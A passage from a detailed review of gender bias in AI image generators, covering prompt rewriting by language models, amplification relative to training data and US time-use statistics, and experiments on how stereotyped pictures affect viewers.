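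The two findings are compatible, because the MAGBIG adjectives all describe the same noun, "person". That noun is feminine in German, French, Spanish and Italian, which might raise the female share for every adjective in those languages. The noun's gender can't explain why "emotional" and "stubborn" would give different shares within the same language.

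## Systems that rewrite the prompt before drawing

Modifiers can come from software as well as from users or researchers. Many recent generators first pass the prompt through a language model, which follows instructions the user never sees and fills in missing detail. A user who types "a person in a café reading a book" may get a picture based partly on colours, clothes and moods that the software added.

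### What the added text contains

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, had the language model Qwen2.5 expand 256 job titles into longer descriptions. For the prompt "an accountant", a system that rewrites prompts works roughly like this:

1. The software joins the user's two words to its hidden instructions. Those of the generator SANA1.5, for example, ask for specifics about colours, shapes, sizes, textures and spatial relationships.
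2. The language model writes a description. In Qwen2.5's version, the accountant has a focused expression, a tailored suit, a white shirt and a tie, and sits at a cluttered desk above a city skyline.
3. The generator draws from this description as it would from a user's own prompt.

This description calls the accountant "they" and contains no gender word. But the tie and the focused expression could both be cues, since Zhang and colleagues found more ties on men and Plitsis and colleagues linked "focusing" with men. Other expansions state a gender outright. The cab driver has "his weathered face", and the credit analyst is a woman in her late twenties.

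Some systems do not write out a new prompt. In Qwen-Image and OmniGen2, a vision-language model processes the user's words and passes its internal numerical representation directly to the part that generates the image. SANA1.5 and FLUX.2 use a language model as the text encoder, though FLUX.2 can also expand the prompt in words first. In all of these systems, hidden instructions can influence the picture, often without producing any text the user could check.

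Companies document some of the rewriting their image generators do. In OpenAI's image tool, a chat model automatically revises the prompt, and developers can read the revised version. In one example from the documentation, the prompt asks for a cat hugging an otter, and the chat model adds that both animals are "cute and friendly". Adding mood words like these to a prompt about a person could make the tool more likely to draw a woman.

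Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar feature for the Imagen generators, which was on by default, though developers could switch it off. The example prompt describes a raccoon in formal clothes and a top hat. One rewrite specifies a tuxedo and another a black suit, both with a bow tie. Formal clothes can also mean an evening gown, so if the prompt were about a person, these rewrites would add a cue that the person is a man, although the top hat already suggested this.

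Hidden instructions can also be written to promote balance. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, the instructions for DALL-E 3 were meant to make pictures more diverse as well as better, and customers of Microsoft's cloud service could not switch them off.

The best evidence on rewritten everyday prompts also comes from DALL-E 3. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* examines how the model rewrote 1,030 prompts about cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. The most common added words included "diverse", "individuals", "man", "woman" and "traditional", so the rewriter often stated a gender that the prompt had left open. The counts don't show which gender it favoured for each activity. The cooking prompts also asked for a couple, which probably accounts for many of the uses of "man" and "woman".

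The word "traditional" provides limited evidence on whether words added to a prompt affect the picture. It appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts for pictures with traditional clothing and 16.6% of those for other pictures. However, about two-thirds of the rewrites containing the word were for cooking prompts, where it could describe the food instead of the clothes. Cooking was also one of the two activities with the most traditional clothing, so part of the association may come from the activity.

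### Generators with and without a language model

Park and colleagues tested whether systems with a language model depict people more uniformly. They used 1,024 prompts, 256 at each of four levels of detail. The first level is a bare job title ("a botanist"). The second adds a demographic attribute ("an Asian botanist"), and the third also adds an action, such as listening to music. Qwen2.5 wrote the fourth level by expanding the bare job titles.

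Four of the eight generators (SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) process the prompt with a language model or vision-language model. The other four, two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use older kinds of text encoder. Each generator made ten pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people in them.

The score measures how far these labels are from an even distribution. It is 0 when the pictures are spread evenly over the categories and 1 when they all fall into one. The overall score is the average of the scores for the four attributes, leaving out any attribute that the prompt states.

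On average, the generators with a language model scored higher at every level, and Qwen-Image scored highest overall. The table gives the scores based on labels from a second model, InternVL3, which are available for six of the generators.

| Generator | Language model | Job title | Plus attribute | Plus action | Expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | no | 0.773 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
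| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | no | 0.756 | 0.801 | 0.827 | 0.841 |
| FLUX.1-dev | no | 0.805 | 0.826 | 0.818 | 0.851 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | no | 0.837 | 0.830 | 0.841 | 0.859 |
| SANA1.5 | yes | 0.845 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Qwen-Image | yes | 0.848 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.881 |

More detail generally raised the score. The two groups differ modestly, by about 0.05 for job titles and 0.03 for expansions. The difference may narrow because every generator receives a language model's text at the last level, even if it doesn't contain a language model itself. Scores near the top of the scale also have less room to differ.

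The groups' scores overlap when GPT-4o does the labelling. FLUX.1 Kontext, which has no language model, scores 0.886, between SANA1.5 at 0.859 and Qwen-Image at 0.897. The generators also differ in size, design and training data, so this comparison can't establish that the language model causes the extra skew.

DALL-E 3 is a possible counterexample. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports 123 women and 751 men in DALL-E 3's pictures, or 14% women. Stable Diffusion XL, which doesn't rewrite prompts, produced 12 women and 1,001 men, or about 1% women. The two generators are also very different in other ways, but the result fits Microsoft's description of instructions meant to promote diversity. The effect of a language model probably depends on its instructions.

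The scores for expansions may overstate the skew that users would see, because Park and colleagues expanded each job title once and drew all ten pictures from that text. If a language model wrote "he" in half of its expansions of a prompt and "she" in the other half, ten pictures from any one expansion would all show the same gender and get the highest possible gender score. A user who got a new expansion for each picture would see men and women equally often. This difference matters in practice because Google's raccoon example shows a separate rewrite for each picture.

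The comparison most relevant to everyday scenes is between prompts with and without an action. Adding the action lowered the gender score from 0.940 to 0.921 on SANA1.5 but raised it from 0.909 to 0.936 on Qwen-Image, again with InternVL3's labels. The effect on gender is therefore inconsistent, even though the overall score rises for most generators. All of these prompts also name a job, which could easily outweigh an action such as listening to music.

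### Removing or replacing the hidden instructions

To find out what the hidden instructions contribute, Park and colleagues encoded the job titles with and without them. They measured the gender association of each encoded prompt as follows:

association = similarity to words for men − similarity to words for women

The gender words included "man", "he", "woman" and "she". Without the hidden instructions, the associations were weaker in both directions. The researchers also had the language model write out text from the encoded prompts, and this text contained fewer gender words when they removed the instructions.

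The demographics in the written-out text matched those in the pictures in 64% of cases. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would match by chance. If 70% of the texts and 70% of the pictures were male, for example, they would match 58% of the time even if they were unrelated. Some of these generators also never use a written-out prompt, so the text is only a way to inspect the encoding.

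The pictures changed much less. The table gives the gender scores with the normal instructions, with no instructions, and with FairPro, the remedy Park and colleagues propose. They also tested on TIBET, an existing set of prompts.

| Generator and prompts | Normal instructions | No instructions | FairPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, own prompts | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| SANA1.5, own prompts | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
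| Qwen-Image, TIBET | 0.950 | 0.922 | 0.870 |
| SANA1.5, TIBET | 0.933 | 0.899 | 0.850 |

Removing the instructions made almost no difference to the gender skew on the researchers' own prompts and only a small difference on TIBET. Most of the skew in these two generators must therefore come from something else, such as the language model's own associations or the training pictures. Park and colleagues call the instructions a pathway for bias, a claim that their text measurements support better than their pictures do.

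FairPro replaces the fixed instructions with new ones for each prompt. The system's own language model first identifies stereotypes the prompt might trigger, then writes instructions that avoid them. The system then encodes the prompt with the new instructions. A prompt for "a female data engineer" should still produce images of women, but their age and ethnicity can vary.

The improvement is real but leaves the pictures far from balanced. Under the usual straight-line distance and the study's three gender categories, Qwen-Image's drop from 0.925 to 0.816 corresponds to a change from about 95:5 to 87:13 for a typical prompt. (On that scale, even an equal split between men and women scores 0.5, because the third category stays empty.)

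FairPro needs no retraining. It adds about 1.6 seconds per prompt, which increases the total time by 5% on Qwen-Image and 23% on the faster SANA1.5. Scores on a general test of how well pictures follow their prompts fell by no more than 0.003. But for bare job titles, the similarity between SANA1.5's pictures and their prompts fell slightly, from 0.275 to 0.262.

Simpler remedies did not work. Fairness instructions written without regard to the user's prompt raised the overall score for job titles from 0.859 to 0.880 on Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 on SANA1.5. Rewriting the user's prompt instead of the hidden instructions changed the scores by less than 0.01. One rewrite turned "a doctor" into "a healthcare professional in diverse settings", which specifies varied settings but not the person's gender.

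### Sensitivity to wording across Stable Diffusion versions

A rewriter matters more if small changes in wording strongly affect the generator's images. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, measured this effect in four generations of Stable Diffusion, none of which rewrites the prompt. They put each of 20 occupations into five wordings, including "a photo of", "a headshot of" and "a person working as", and made 20 pictures of each combination.

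Their sensitivity measure is the standard deviation of the percentage of men across the five wordings. Its average over the occupations was 9.6 percentage points on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 12.0 on both 2.1 and XL, and 13.3 on 3 Medium.

Much of this variation could be chance. Even if the wording had no effect, independent samples of 20 pictures would vary by an average of up to about 9 points for occupations this lopsided. Gupta and Brown reused the same starting noises for every wording, which probably reduces the chance variation somewhat. The 9.6 for version 1.5 is therefore weak evidence of any sensitivity to wording, while the 13.3 for 3 Medium is harder to attribute to chance.

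The newer model's shares could also change more because they were closer to even. On 3 Medium, 45% of the teachers and social workers were men, compared with more than 70% on each of the older versions. Some of the increase may therefore come from this better balance rather than from a stronger effect of wording.

Gupta and Brown tested only occupations. Their prompts for a "cleaner" gave 80% to 92% men on all four versions, whereas *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) reports that a closely related activity, "person cleaning", gave 98% to 100% women on three Stable Diffusion versions. As with "a chef" and "cooking in the kitchen", a rewriter that replaced the activity with the job title could reverse the gender without adding any gender words.

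### Current commercial systems

In commercial systems, the wording of "a person" alone can greatly change the share of pictures that show women. Balestri compared four near-synonyms, each with the word "photorealistic" added, and made 400 pictures per wording with each system. The table gives the female shares.

| Wording | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
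| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

With 400 pictures, the margin of error is at most 5 points, so the differences on OpenAI's system are too large to be due to chance. They are also much larger than most effects of a setting or an object. "Individuals" was one of the words DALL-E 3's rewriter added most often. If a rewriter for GPT Image 1.5 changed "a person" to "an individual", the female share could fall from 36% to 8%, even though both wordings are neutral.

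Balestri treated both systems as black boxes, so the results don't show whether a rewriter contributed to these differences. The prompts also didn't mention any activity, place or object.

*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) covered more systems but only professions. Its 75 prompts briefly described a setting, tool or task, and each system made one picture per prompt in July and August 2025. The percentage of men ranged from 46.7% on Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% on Recraft V3, with 52.0% on Google's Imagen 4 and 66.7% on OpenAI's GPT Image 1. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 to 11 points, so the order of systems in the middle is uncertain. Contreras did not compare results with and without prompt rewriting.

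Several of the systems in these studies are no longer available. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 on 4 March 2026, and OpenAI shut down GPT Image 1 on 23 October. Google ended access to Imagen through its cloud service on 30 June, according to cljdoc, a site that hosts software documentation.

Newer systems do more processing before they draw. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can search the web and develop a basic prompt into a more detailed picture. The Decoder reports that Google's Nano Banana Pro also reasons before drawing. Neither the 2.0 card nor OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* gives figures on gender. Both concentrate on harmful content, such as sexual or violent pictures.

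No 2026 study appears to have measured the female share for everyday prompts on current commercial systems. The comparison of nationalities used everyday activities on Nano Banana Pro, but it recorded clothing instead of gender, and Google's interface returned no rewritten prompts.

OpenAI's interfaces would allow a fairly direct test. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, developers can call the image model directly or go through a chat model, where the documented prompt revision happens. A researcher could send the café prompt through each route 200 times, with the same image model, and save every revised prompt. An audit that calls the image model directly may miss rewriting that affects chatbot users.

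Suppose 40% of the pictures from the direct route show women. Of the 200 revised prompts, 10 mention a woman, 90 mention a man and 100 remain neutral. If the gendered prompts produce the stated gender and 40% of the pictures from the neutral ones show women, the chat route yields 50 women in 200 pictures, or 25%. The added gender words would then explain the whole drop. If only 20% of the pictures from the neutral prompts showed women, the total would fall to 15%, and the researcher could search the neutral prompts for mentions of ties, focused expressions and other cues.

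## Whether the pictures copy or exaggerate the training data and real life

The female share of 9% for gaming is very lopsided, but it isn't enough to tell whether the generators exaggerate. Amplification means that a gender imbalance is larger in the pictures than in whatever they are compared with. Researchers compare the pictures with the training data, meaning the captioned pictures from which a generator learned, or with real life, such as the proportion of gamers who are women.

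Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, warn against confusing exaggerating the training data with exaggerating real life. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, compared generated pictures with real-world statistics, which can't show whether the generator exaggerated its training data or copied it. If women are 40% of gamers but only 10% of the people in both the training pictures and the generated pictures of gaming, the generator has copied its data's gender balance exactly, and the training pictures are what exaggerate the real imbalance. In that case, the training pictures need changing more than the method of generation does.

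The same formula works for both comparisons:

amplification = |female share in the pictures − 50| − |female share in the comparison − 50|

In the gaming example, this gives 40 − 40 = 0 points against the training data and 40 − 10 = 30 points against real life. The formula fails when the majority changes. A move from 40% to 60% women scores zero, although most people in the pictures are now women.

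### Who appears in web image collections

Early Stable Diffusion models learned from LAION-5B, a collection of web pictures with their captions. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the people in a smaller LAION collection. Of about 200 million people large enough to classify, the software labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, so women made up 45% of those labelled as either. The researchers think this explains why CLIP treats men as the default. It may explain a mild male default, but 45% is too close to half to account for pictures of parking and storage places in which only 10% of the people are women.

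Associations between particular words and genders probably matter more. Only 17% of the pictures showed men and women together, so most captions about people go with pictures of only one gender, which makes such associations easy to learn. Some topics were unusually common in descriptions of particular combinations of gender and ethnicity: ice hockey and auto racing for white men, video games for East Asian men, and pregnancy and flowers for white women.

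These lists compare each group with everyone else in the collection, so they don't show what share of the people pictured with each topic were women. Surfing also stood out for white women, which could happen even if most surfers in the pictures were men, as long as most surfers were white. Cars were not exclusively male either, since Lamborghini was a typical topic for Latina women.

The tone of the captions fits the results for mood words. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% of those for pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. If men and women had equal numbers of non-neutral captions, women would account for 39% of the negative ones. A generator that learned this association would tend to draw men for words such as "unpleasant".

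Gender also correlates with features that captions rarely mention. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) searched two widely used photo collections, COCO and OpenImages, for visual cues to gender that an image classifier could learn. They found such cues throughout both collections, from the average colour of a picture to people's poses and positions, and concluded that removing them all is largely infeasible. This makes it more plausible that colour works as a gender cue, but it doesn't show which colours are associated with women.

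### How closely generators follow their data

In their LAION study, Girrbach and colleagues also tested how well the training data predicts what a generator draws. They used more than 2,000 words for people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the captions containing it, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then generated pictures of each kind of person with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4.

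A straight line relating the two sets of shares explained 64% of the variation between words for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. In a similar test of CLIP's associations, the figure ranged from 57% to 71%, depending on which pictures the researchers used.

A good fit doesn't rule out amplification. If words with 40% women in the training pictures gave 30% in the generated ones, and words with 60% gave 70%, a straight line would fit perfectly even though the generator had doubled every imbalance. The result does show that a word's gender associations in web captions are a good guide to whether the generated pictures will show more women or more men.

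How well this applies to activities and objects is less certain. For CLIP, the fit was looser on a second list of words, probably because that list included more general terms that often appear in captions without people. Names of objects also often appear in such captions. The two generators also learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to resemble the collection they labelled.

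### Recognising cooks and drawing them

Early research on amplification concerned image recognition. *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) examined models that label the activity in a photograph and the gender of the person doing it. In its best-known example, women made up about 67% of cooks in the training photographs and 84% in the model's labels.

A recognition model can become more accurate by exaggerating a pattern in its training data. If two-thirds of the people cooking in that data are women, and a photograph is too blurred to show who is cooking, the model will be right more often by always answering "woman" than by giving that answer two-thirds of the time. An image generator doesn't have one correct answer to predict, and if it matched the same data perfectly, about two-thirds of the people it showed cooking would be women.

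### Why the training-data comparison can mislead

Even so, the first comparisons suggested that generators greatly exaggerated their training data. Preethi Seshadri, Sameer Singh and Yanai Elazar investigated why in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. For each of 62 occupations, they compared 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation with 500 pictures generated from each of four short prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify gender imbalances by 12.57 percentage points on average.

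Much of that difference came from the captions. The prompts never stated a gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, and they did so more often when the gender was unexpected. For example, captions indicated gender for 68% of the pictures of female mechanics and 30% of the pictures of male mechanics.

Suppose the training data contains 100 pictures of mechanics, 20 of women and 80 of men. At those rates, about 6 of the women and 56 of the men have captions without gender words, so women make up only 10% of those pictures. A generator that draws 10% women for "a mechanic" therefore matches the pictures whose captions most resemble the prompt, but seems to have halved the share of women when compared with all 100 pictures.

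Seshadri, Singh and Elazar therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts. The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

| Training captions in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Only those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 | 6.01 |
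| Both adjustments | 4.35 | 3.59 |

The two adjustments together removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. When the researchers instead used the training captions as prompts, only 0.68 points of amplification remained on version 1.4, or 2.05 points for captions without gender words.

The amplification that remained after both adjustments depended on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". For attorneys, the portrait wording produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. This is evidence against "portrait" being a general cue for a woman.

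These averages cover only occupations where the same gender was the majority in both the training data and the generated pictures. The adjustments explain the skew but don't reduce it, so someone who types "a mechanic" still gets fewer women than the training pictures of mechanics would suggest.

The same problem could be worse for everyday activities. The word "mechanic" already identifies the person in a caption, but a caption about mowing a lawn needs a separate noun for the person, and "man" or "woman" is an obvious choice. Captions that say "a person mowing a lawn" may therefore be rare and unrepresentative. Hidden instructions also complicate the comparison.

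### Stronger guidance and more steps

Guidance gives a generator a way to exaggerate even data that it has learned accurately. Kim and colleagues separate the two sources of bias by comparing the pictures at a chosen guidance scale with those at a reference scale, usually 1:

total bias = (share at chosen scale − share at reference scale) + (share at reference scale − target share)

Suppose comparable training pictures show 45% women, and the generator's pictures show 43% women at a guidance scale of 1 and 30% at a guidance scale of 4. Guidance then accounts for 13 points of the 15-point difference between the training pictures and the pictures generated at a scale of 4, and the model accounts for the other 2.

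One test compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, each worded four ways, to see whether guidance widens real-life imbalances. US workforce statistics determined each occupation's majority gender. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance raised that gender's share of the images in 96.2% of cases where men are the majority, but only 39.6% of cases where women are. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

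This test doesn't include the training data. Roos and colleagues could compare output with training data because they trained small models themselves, on collections whose imbalance they knew. In one collection, almost all the young faces were women's and almost all the old faces were men's. Stronger guidance increased the models' bias, which was lower than the training data's with weak guidance and few denoising steps, and higher with strong guidance. The same trained model can therefore reduce or amplify an imbalance, depending on its settings.

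The number of steps can also affect the gender balance. For "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men on Stable Diffusion 2.1 ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps. Each setting had hundreds or thousands of pictures, so chance is unlikely to explain this. The researchers didn't measure the gender balance of lawyers in LAION, so the result shows that the bias changed, but not that the model amplified a bias in its training data.

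Both findings come from occupations or artificial collections, not from prompts about hobbies or objects.

### Occupations compared with the US workforce

In their study of everyday prompts, Girrbach and colleagues could measure amplification against real life only for occupations. They counted how often the majority gender had a larger share in the pictures than in the workforce. The table shows their counts as percentages of male-majority and female-majority occupations.

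| Generator | Male majority amplified | Female majority amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

This measure counts an increase of one point the same as an increase of 40. If the pictures matched the workforce apart from small random errors, about half of the occupations would still count as amplified. The share is far above half for male-majority occupations, which is strong evidence of amplification. For female-majority occupations, some results are above half and others below, so the evidence is mixed.

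The researchers suppose that the same amplification happens outside occupations. They had no statistics to test this, but suitable ones exist for many household and leisure activities. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) checked a survey about domestic tasks against some of these statistics, including Gallup polling and national health surveys from Nigeria, Kenya and India. The survey answers agreed closely with these sources (a correlation of 0.94), though the check covered only eight comparisons.

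### Everyday activities compared with time-use records

The most detailed US figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). In 2025, interviewers asked about 6,100 people aged 15 or over to list everything they had done the day before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives the percentage of women (W) and men (M) who did each activity on an average day. Women are about 51% of this population, so:

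women's share of participants = (0.51 × W) / (0.51 × W + 0.49 × M)

On an average day, 23.9% of women and 8.4% of men did laundry. Adjusted for the shares of women and men in the population, women were 75% of the people doing laundry (12.2 / (12.2 + 4.1)).

Shares of time may be a fairer comparison, because a picture shows a single moment, and people who spend longer on an activity are more likely to be doing it at any given moment. Women's share of the total time can be calculated by multiplying W and M by the average hours that female and male participants spent. For example, women were 45% of the people doing lawn and garden work but accounted for 34% of the time spent on it, because the men averaged 2.29 hours and the women 1.43.

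Removing mixed-gender pictures makes female shares more extreme, so the comparison also has to allow for this. If every picture originally showed two people with independent genders, the odds that any one person was a woman would be the square root of the measured odds. The third column applies this correction, which is probably too large in most cases, to test whether the exaggeration would remain.

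| Prompts | Female share | If two people per picture | Closest survey category | Women's share of participants | Women's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry | 68% | 59% | Laundry | 75% | 79% |
| Dishes | 66% | 58% | Kitchen and food cleanup | 68% | 72% |
| Cleaning, vacuuming | 56% | 53% | Interior cleaning | 68% | 70% |
| Baking | 76% | 64% | Food and drink preparation | 56% | 63% |
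| Baby care | 88% | 73% | Physical care of household children | 66% | 70% |
| Pets | 81% | 67% | Animals and pets | 60% | 60% |
| Shopping | 83% | 69% | Buying consumer goods | 55% | 59% |
| Volunteering | 82% | 68% | Volunteering | 52% | 51% |
| Watching TV | 13% | 28% | Watching TV | 50% | 47% |
| Gaming | 9% | 24% | Playing games | 41% | 32% |
| Yard work | 16% | 30% | Lawn and garden care | 45% | 34% |
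| Car maintenance | 8% | 23% | Vehicles | 25% | 16% |

The pictures show women doing **indoor chores** more often than men, but the gap is smaller than in real life for laundry and cleaning, and about the same for dishes. This goes against the idea that generators amplify everyday stereotypes in general.

Images of **cooking** seem to roughly copy real life. Hammad and Sowah's kitchen prompt produced a modest majority of women on two of three generators, in line with the survey, where women accounted for 56% of participants and 63% of the time. The third generator, Stable Diffusion XL, leaned more clearly toward women. The baking prompts produced a higher share of women, but the survey doesn't separate baking from other cooking.

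The pictures of **childcare** match real life in showing mostly women, but they may exaggerate the imbalance. The measured 88% women for baby care is well above the survey figures, though the correction for two people removes most of the gap. The survey category also covers children up to 17, but looking at homes with younger children doesn't close the gap. In homes with a child under six, women spent 1.3 hours a day on physical care and men 38 minutes, so women would do 67% of this care if those homes had equal numbers of women and men.

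The pictures probably exaggerate the stereotype for **lawn care**, but it's hard to tell by how much because the survey combines mowing with gardening and watering, which may attract more women. The pictures differ by task too, with a female share of 46% for watering the lawn but far lower for mowing. The result for car maintenance is also uncertain. The measured female share of 8% is below both survey figures, but the corrected 23% is not. The survey figures are also based on few people, since only about 1% of women worked on a vehicle on an average day.

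Women do more **shopping and pet care** than men in real life, but the pictures exaggerate their majority, even after the correction.

**Gaming** is the clearest exaggeration of a real difference. The survey's category includes board games, but the gap is larger with figures for video games alone. Men are 53% of US players and women 46%, according to AFP's *US gamers getting older as industry reports growth*. The Entertainment Software Association's *Two-Thirds of Americans Play Video Games Every Week* (2026) words this as "53% of men and 46% of women actively playing", which would mean that only about half of Americans play and would contradict its title.

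The association represents the games industry, which has an interest in showing that its audience is broad, but its survey was large. TechSpot's *ESA report finds 212 million Americans now play video games weekly* (2026) reports that it had more than 13,500 respondents and counted anyone aged 5 to 90 who played for at least an hour a week. That low threshold may include many casual players. Women's share of the time spent on games partly adjusts for casual play, and at 32% it is still far above 9%.

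**Television and volunteering** show almost no gender difference in the survey, so the pictures show an imbalance that is largely absent from real life. Women are half of the people who watch television on an average day, but only 13% of those in the pictures. Girrbach and colleagues link this to earlier research in which young men watched more television than young women. The 2025 figures for everyone aged 15 or over show only a small gender difference in viewing time, and even the corrected share of women in the pictures is well below their share of real viewers.

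For **money**, the pictures may reverse the real pattern. Women are 60% of the people who manage household finances on an average day, but the pictures for prompts about making money, which include "worrying about money and time", show about 24% women. Managing finances and making money are too different for a firm conclusion. For regular work, the pictures show 34% women, compared with 46% of the people who work on an average day, so they exaggerate a real but small male majority.

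All these comparisons are rough. The survey covers only the United States, but the generators' training pictures came from many countries. US figures are still a reasonable first choice because the activities in the prompts came from American workers. The survey records only a person's main activity at each moment, so it misses childcare that someone does while cooking. A government shutdown also stopped the interviews for six weeks in autumn 2025. These problems could shift a share by several points, but they are unlikely to explain the gaps for television or gaming.

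Surveys are less useful for places and objects, because they rarely record who is near a metal object or standing in a car park. The labelled LAION pictures could at least show whether the generators copied those associations. A researcher could find the captions that mention a guitar, a car park or a games console, separate those with gender words from those without, and calculate the female share in each group. Video games are prominent among the topics for East Asian men, which suggests that some of the male skew in gaming was already in the web pictures, but only such a count could show how much.

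## Effects on people who see or choose the pictures

Researchers agree that generators draw women and men differently, but they disagree about which differences are a problem. Zhang and colleagues, who counted garments, prefer the word "difference" to "bias", partly because they had no figures for how often real men and women wear each garment and so couldn't tell whether the generators exaggerated anything. They still see a risk that pictures of men in suits and women in dresses could reinforce existing stereotypes, and that generated pictures, as they become part of the culture, could create new ones.

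In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia write that linking women with dresses may not be an issue, while linking women with kitchens might be. They argue that because objects are unevenly distributed in real life and across cultures, an uneven count doesn't establish harm, and researchers have to judge each association in its cultural context. They don't explain why kitchens might be worse than dresses. Presumably linking women with kitchens suggests that they ought to do unpaid work, while a dress is more a matter of taste. But a generator that seldom manages to draw a man in a dress still fails the user who asks for one, whether or not its pictures affect what other viewers believe.

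Girrbach and colleagues are more worried about repetition. They argue that if pictures seldom show women working or earning money, this could reinforce the norm that women are caretakers and men are breadwinners. They also point out that people use generated pictures in advertisements and presentations, and that developers use them to train other models. Their argument applies even to pictures that don't exaggerate real differences. Women make up a smaller share of the people in the laundry pictures than of the people who do laundry in real life, but the pictures still repeat the traditional division of housework. The argument assumes that pictures change what viewers think, which the researchers did not test.

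People disagree about whether the pictures are biased partly because they use different standards. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* explains that some people call any uneven gender split biased, while others call a split biased only if it differs from real life. Women are the majority in pictures of people doing laundry, but a smaller majority than in real life, so the pictures show too many women by the first standard and too few by the second. Pictures of people watching television show mostly men, although real viewers are evenly split, so they show too few women by both standards.

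### Adults who saw pictures of workers

The most closely related large experiment on viewers, by Guilbeault and colleagues, used online searches for occupations instead of generated pictures. Participants looked up occupations and then moved a slider to show which gender they associated with each one (Stanford University, 2024). People who searched for images had stronger gender associations than people who searched for text. The same difference appeared on an implicit association test, which infers associations from how quickly people sort words, and some of the bias remained three days later.

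The experiment is good evidence that images can strengthen gender associations more than text does, but weaker evidence about stereotyped pictures, because it compared images with text rather than images skewed toward one gender with balanced ones.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues (2025) made that second comparison with generated pictures in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias*. Their three studies included 1,881 people in the United States, who thought they were evaluating a prototype generator. Participants picked prompts from a list and for each one saw four pictures that the researchers had already made with Stable Diffusion XL. Twelve prompts named occupations, such as nurse and physicist, and six named things such as books or a DVD. The researchers controlled how many of the workers were women by choosing which pictures to show.

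Participants then took an implicit association test on gender and brilliance. A score of 0 means no association, and a higher score means a stronger association of brilliance with men. The table gives the average scores.

| Pictures shown | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.18 | – |
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Workers, all four fitting the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
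| Workers, three fitting and one random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Workers, two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| Workers, all four against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The stereotyped pictures did not strengthen the association. For the most stereotyped set, the results are compatible with an increase of up to about 0.16 standard deviations, so they rule out a large immediate effect but not a small one. Each participant saw 48 pictures of workers in a single session. Sim and colleagues suggest that the association was already strong and that this was too few pictures to strengthen it further.

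Pictures that contradicted the stereotype lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations in Study 1, compared with pictures of objects. The reduction in Study 2 was 0.13, which could easily be due to chance, and in Study 3 the score was slightly higher than with objects. The researchers ran Study 3 in February 2025, shortly after the US presidential inauguration, and suggest that participants may have been tired of news about diversity policies and AI. A simpler explanation is that the true effect is small or zero. Pooling the three comparisons gives a reduction of about 0.11 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.12.

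The pictures had no clear effect on what participants said they believed about gender and brilliance. People who used image generators more often expressed more sexist views in Studies 1 and 2, but this correlation doesn't show that the generators caused those views. Men also expressed more sexist views than women in Study 1, so the correlation could arise partly because men use generators more.

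Generated pictures can affect how people judge someone who isn't in them. In an experiment in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), people rated the same real candidates lower after seeing AI-generated faces than others did after seeing real faces. That result concerns attractiveness and probably reflects a contrast between polished faces and ordinary ones. The worry about gender stereotypes is instead that viewers will expect real people to resemble the pictures.

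### Children, toys and colours

Experiments on children are closer to everyday life because they concern play instead of jobs. In *Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children's Gender Flexibility* (2018), Spinner, Cameron and Calogero showed 82 British children aged four to seven a magazine page with a picture of a boy and a girl their own age. Some saw the girl with a toy pony and the boy with a toy car, while the others saw the toys swapped.

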